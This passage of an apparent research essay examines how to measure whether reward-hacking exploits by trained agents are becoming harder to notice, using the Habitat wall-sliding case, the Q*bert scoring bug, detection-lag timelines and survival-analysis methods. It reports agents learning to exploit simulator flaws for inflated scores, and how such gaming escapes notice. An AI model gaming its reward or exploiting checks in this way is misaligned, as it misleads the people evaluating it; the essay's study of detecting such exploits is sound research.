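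Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. They ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee something that now seems obvious. They also consider the experimenters well placed to report their own surprise.

Hindsight bias could distort any attempt to grade the recorded exploits by subtlety today. Many people in the field know the boat race exploit and would struggle to imagine being surprised by it. If they know the older exploits better than the newer ones, they will tend to rate the older ones as more obvious. Exploits would then appear to have become subtler over time even if they had not.

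Researchers could avoid much of this bias by asking people to predict exploits. They could give volunteers a description of the environment and the reward, and ask for ways to score well without doing the task. The share who listed the real exploit would measure how foreseeable it was. Researchers would have to exclude anyone who already knew the case, which would rule out many people for the famous examples.

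Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, perhaps with physiological measurements taken while they work. Such a survey could show how common surprise is now, but not how surprised people were in 1994.

### The exploits nobody noticed

The record contains only exploits that somebody noticed, so the subtlest ones are missing. Even a perfect measure of subtlety, applied to every recorded case, would leave them out.

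Suppose agents use 100 obvious exploits and 100 subtle ones, and people notice 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. The record will contain 90 obvious exploits and 10 subtle ones. If better tools let people notice 30 percent of the subtle ones, the record will contain 30 of them, and their share will rise from 10 to 25 percent. The recorded exploits will have become more numerous and, on average, subtler, even though the agents have not changed.

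Even calculating the true reward, as Pan and colleagues did, would not have revealed the disconnected cells in Thompson's circuit, because the circuit's output was correct. To find an exploit of that kind, a designer has to think of the property it damages, such as the circuit's ability to work on another chip, and then measure it.

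## How long do exploits go unnoticed?

The time people take to notice an exploit could serve as a measure of its subtlety, and it should be growing if agents' exploits are becoming harder to notice. But reports seldom include the date when an agent first used the exploit, and it is easy to count from the date the bug was introduced instead.

### Three clocks

The age of a flaw runs from the day it enters the software to the day somebody recognises the exploit. The waiting time runs from the day the flaw enters the software to the first time an agent uses it. The detection lag runs from that first use to recognition. If the flaw appears at time F, an agent first uses it at U, and somebody recognises the exploit at R, then

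R − F = (U − F) + (R − U).

The age is the waiting time plus the detection lag. A long waiting time means the exploit was hard to find or few agents were looking. Only the detection lag depends on how hard the exploit is to notice.

In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported a scoring bug in the Atari version of Q*bert, about 35 years after the game came out in 1983. Most of that time passed before anyone was training agents on Atari games. The agent found the bug within five hours of training, and the researchers probably noticed soon afterward because its score of nearly a million was hard to miss. An earlier agent may have found the bug without anyone noticing, but a score that high would have stood out in a table of results.

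A flaw much newer than the one in Q*bert can have a much longer detection lag. If agents start exploiting a flaw in a simulator's first month and nobody notices until the simulator is two years old, the lag is almost two years.

### Robots that slid along walls

Habitat is a simulator of building interiors for training robots to navigate. In one of its tasks, the agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point given by its distance and direction. It can turn left, turn right, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. Facebook AI Research ran a public challenge on this task in 2019.

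The main score in the challenge was success weighted by path length, or SPL. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores l / max(p, l), where l is the length of the shortest possible route and p is the length of the agent's route. If the shortest route is 10 metres, an agent that succeeds after travelling 12.5 metres scores 0.8.

When a forward step would have ended inside a wall, Habitat moved the agent to a nearby open point instead of stopping it, so the agent slid along the obstacle. Habitat then counted the straight line between the old and new positions as the distance travelled, even if that line passed through the wall. Video games often let characters slide because it makes them easier to control, but a real robot's bump sensors make it stop.

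The score could not reveal impossible shortcuts. If the shortest legal route is 10 metres and an agent cuts corners to finish in 9.5 metres, it scores 10 / max(9.5, 10) = 1, the same as an agent that follows the legal route.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) exposed the problem in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* by testing the same agents in the simulator and on a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room and scanned each arrangement to make a replica in Habitat. They trained nine agents and tested each one on five routes per arrangement, with three attempts per route, in both the real room and the replica. This gave 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

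With the 2019 challenge settings, the correlation between success in the simulator and success on the robot was 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. SPL predicted real performance better, with a correlation of 0.603, but it still put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

Kadian and colleagues looked for the cause and found that agents were sliding. They added an option to Habitat to turn sliding off. With the best settings they found, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell to five.

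### How much was due to sliding?

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had sliding off and no random error. The challenge settings also had no random error, so the two differed only in sliding. The robot's size, camera and turning angle differed from those in the actual 2019 challenge but were the same in both simulated tests. The rise from 0.18 to 0.844 therefore came from turning sliding off.

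The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only nine agents. The 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same nine agents, so new agents might show a somewhat lower correlation than 0.844.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the agents had learned to exploit sliding. Six of the nine had trained with sliding off, so they couldn't have learned to. The table gives the average SPL for each group.

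| Training conditions | Agents | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding off, random movement errors | 6 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sliding on, exact movements | 3 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Turning sliding on raised the average score by 0.13 even for agents that had never trained with it, because sliding helps any agent that bumps into a wall, even by accident. The agents that trained with sliding gained 0.20, so perhaps 0.07 of their gain came from learned exploitation. This is a rough estimate, since one of those three agents accounts for most of the difference.

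The agents that trained with sliding also did slightly better on the real robot. This is surprising, because Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". But only one of the two groups trained with movement errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

The detection lag is just as hard to estimate. If agents were already sliding when the challenge ended in mid-2019, about six months passed before Kadian's paper appeared in December. But other simulators also allowed sliding by default, including DeepMind Lab, which dates from 2016. If agents had been exploiting it there from the start, the lag was about three years. The estimate depends on whether sliding in two simulators counts as one exploit or two, and on what agents did in runs that nobody has rechecked.

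### How the exploit outlived its discovery

The challenge organisers acted quickly. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the next contest opened on 24 February 2020 with sliding disabled. The winning agent in the same navigation task succeeded in only 28 percent of episodes. The organisers had also removed the agent's perfect knowledge of its position, added errors to its movements and sensors, and made it wider, so this figure does not isolate the effect of disabling sliding.

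In June 2020, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues set rules in *ObjectNav Revisited* for a task in which the agent must find a type of object, such as a chair. They turned sliding off for the Habitat version and published the complete configuration file to help prevent inconsistencies. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also turned sliding off, so that the agent could not "cheat in simulation by sliding along obstacles".

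But Habitat's default setting did not change. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied agents that are given a photograph and must find where it was taken. A method called FGPrompt, which learned only from reward, had done almost as well as DEBiT, a more elaborate method whose vision system had extra training beforehand. This suggested that the extra training might be unnecessary.

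Monaci and colleagues examined the public code for six navigation methods. Sliding was turned off in five of them but left on in FGPrompt. The mistake was easy to miss because Habitat can combine settings from several files. FGPrompt's code included a file that turned sliding off, but nothing seemed to use it. The researchers had to run the program to confirm that the agents could slide.

They then trained both designs with and without sliding. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached its destination.

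| Training and test conditions | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

With sliding, the two designs were 7 points apart. Without it, they were 50 points apart, and the extra training no longer looked unnecessary.

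Testing the agent without sliding accounts for 29 points of the fall from 83.6 to 31.7 percent, and training it without sliding accounts for the other 23. Monaci and colleagues suggest that the agent trained without sliding kept getting stuck and seldom came near its destination, so it had little chance to learn what to do there. Training with sliding had therefore helped the agent learn, as well as inflating its score.

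DEBiT gives better evidence of learned exploitation. When tested without sliding, the agent trained with sliding scored 22 points lower than the agent trained without it. Both had the same fixed vision system, so the difference came from what they had learned to do with it. In many of its failures, the agent trained with sliding got stuck and ran out of time, probably because it had learned to slide along obstacles.

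Some benchmarks openly continued to allow sliding. One was R2R-CE, in which an agent follows written directions through a building. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) notes that R2R-CE allowed sliding while a related benchmark, RxR-CE, did not. Agents in RxR-CE easily got stuck, and they did significantly better when the researchers turned sliding on. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to leave it on, since their agents learn faster and score higher.

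Sliding was still standard in R2R-CE in October 2026. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found that, depending on the system, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successful episodes included at least one collision. These figures cover any contact with an obstacle, including accidental bumps as well as deliberate sliding. Newer systems navigated better than those from 2020, but their successful routes were no less likely to include a collision. OmniNav succeeded in 67.5 percent of episodes with sliding and 31.4 percent without.

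New simulators also include sliding. *Image2Sim* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns photographs and videos into navigable scenes and supports "physically plausible sliding along obstacle boundaries". This does not necessarily create the same exploit, since the system plans its training routes to stay away from obstacles, and agents trained in it also navigated successfully in the real world.

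An exploit can therefore stay in use long after it is discovered. The Habitat challenge removed sliding less than three months after Kadian's paper appeared, but R2R-CE still allowed it almost seven years later. Sliding lasted because the default setting never changed, the configuration files were complicated, and sliding made the task easier. Its persistence doesn't show that the exploit was subtle, since anyone who read the 2019 paper could have looked for it.

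A list that ignores this distinction could count the same exploit twice, recording Kadian's discovery in 2019 and Monaci's in 2025 as separate cases. The second case's detection lag would then start when FGPrompt's agents first slid, although researchers already knew about the exploit. A better record would have one entry for the exploit, with separate dates for its discovery, for each project later found to be affected, and for its removal.

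### Why recent exploits look easy to notice

Even with accurate dates, an average of the recorded lags would be misleading. A list made in 2018 can include an exploit that first appeared in 2000 and took five years to notice, but not one that first appeared in 2015 and took just as long. Recent exploits enter the list only if somebody notices them quickly, so they look less subtle than older ones.

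Suppose agents first used five exploits in 2000 and another five in 2015. In each group, the five exploits go unnoticed for 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 years. In 2018, a collector lists the exploits noticed so far.

| Year of first use | Lags in the list | Not yet noticed | Average lag in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 years | 0 | 5.2 years |
| 2015 | 1 and 2 years | 3 | 1.5 years |

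The average lag seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds, although nothing about the exploits or the observers has changed.

When a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived for at least a certain time, and they call such data right-censored. The lags for the three unnoticed exploits are likewise right-censored at three years, because they are known only to be at least that long.

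The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses this partial information. At each lag, it calculates the share of exploits that remained unnoticed, among those that were still under observation and had gone unnoticed until then. It then multiplies these shares together.

| Years since first use | Unnoticed and under observation | Noticed | Estimated share still unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
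| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

After three years, the three unnoticed exploits drop out of the calculation because nobody has observed them for longer. At four years, one of the remaining three is noticed, so the estimated share still unnoticed falls by a third, from 60 percent to 40 percent. The estimated median lag is therefore four years, which is correct, whereas the median of the seven lags in the list is only two years.

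This calculation requires knowing that the three unnoticed exploits exist. Researchers could know this if they had planted the exploits, or if a separate team had found them in saved runs. An ordinary list of exploits leaves out the unnoticed ones, and statisticians call such data right-truncated.

A related method needs only the seven listed exploits. It starts from the longest lag and works backwards, at each step using only exploits that first appeared early enough for a lag of that length to show up in the list. Five exploits meet this condition at 12 years, and four of them had shorter lags. Of those four, three had lags shorter than 7 years, and of those three, two had lags shorter than 4. At 2 years the recent exploits can be included too, and two of the four with lags of 2 years or less had a lag of only 1. Multiplying these shares gives

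4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/4 = 1/5.

The method correctly estimates that people notice one-fifth of the exploits within a year, but only because the lags are the same in both groups. Someone asking whether newer exploits are subtler cannot assume that. The method also leaves out exploits that nobody will ever notice.

A fairer comparison uses the share of each group that people noticed within the same amount of time. In the example, people noticed two of the five exploits in each group within three years, or 40 percent. If the newer exploits were subtler, people might have noticed only one of the five in that time, after a year. The newer group's share would then fall to 20 percent, correctly indicating greater subtlety. But the average lag of the newer exploits in the list would fall from 1.5 years to 1, making them look even easier to notice.

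Nobody can notice an exploit once researchers have deleted the recordings and abandoned the simulator. The Kaplan-Meier method would assume that people would eventually have noticed it, at the same rate as other exploits. An analysis should instead count such exploits separately as lost.

### What researchers would have to record

If researchers save a copy of the agent every week, they can date the first use of an exploit to within a week by finding two consecutive copies where only the later one uses it. They also need the simulator's version and settings, since a single setting allowed FGPrompt's agents to slide.

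The date of recognition should be when somebody first identified the behaviour as an exploit, even if they published it much later. Recording what led to the discovery would also help. In Habitat it was a comparison with a real robot, and in the later case it was an inspection of other researchers' code.

The third requirement is a measure of how hard people were looking. Suppose an observer has a 2 percent chance of noticing an exploit in each hour of watching, so noticing it takes 50 hours on average. A team that watches for one hour a month will take about four years, and a team that watches for ten hours a month will take about five months. The lag is about 50 hours of observation for both teams, but measuring it in months would make the exploit look ten times as subtle to the first team.

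Hours of checking are not always comparable either. People could have watched simulated agents succeed for a long time without suspecting that sliding mattered, whereas 40.5 hours of tests with a robot revealed that it did. A useful log would therefore describe the kind of check as well as its length.

The existing collections lack most of this information. Krakovna's spreadsheet doesn't record when each exploit was first used or recognized. Shihab and colleagues report when gaming emerged during training, but not how long it would have gone unnoticed without their checks. Roth and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so they knew about them from the start.

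Software projects are better at recording the age of a flaw. Version-control systems date each change to a program, so developers can often find out when a flaw entered the code and when somebody fixed it. But the history does not show when an agent first exploited the flaw, so the time a flaw stays hidden in software is closer to its age than to its detection lag.

Researchers could use public code to measure how long a known exploit persists. They could extend the check by Monaci and colleagues to every navigation project that uses Habitat, and record whether sliding was on in each year since 2019. To measure how long the exploit went unnoticed, they would also need agents saved before December 2019, to find out when agents first learned to slide.
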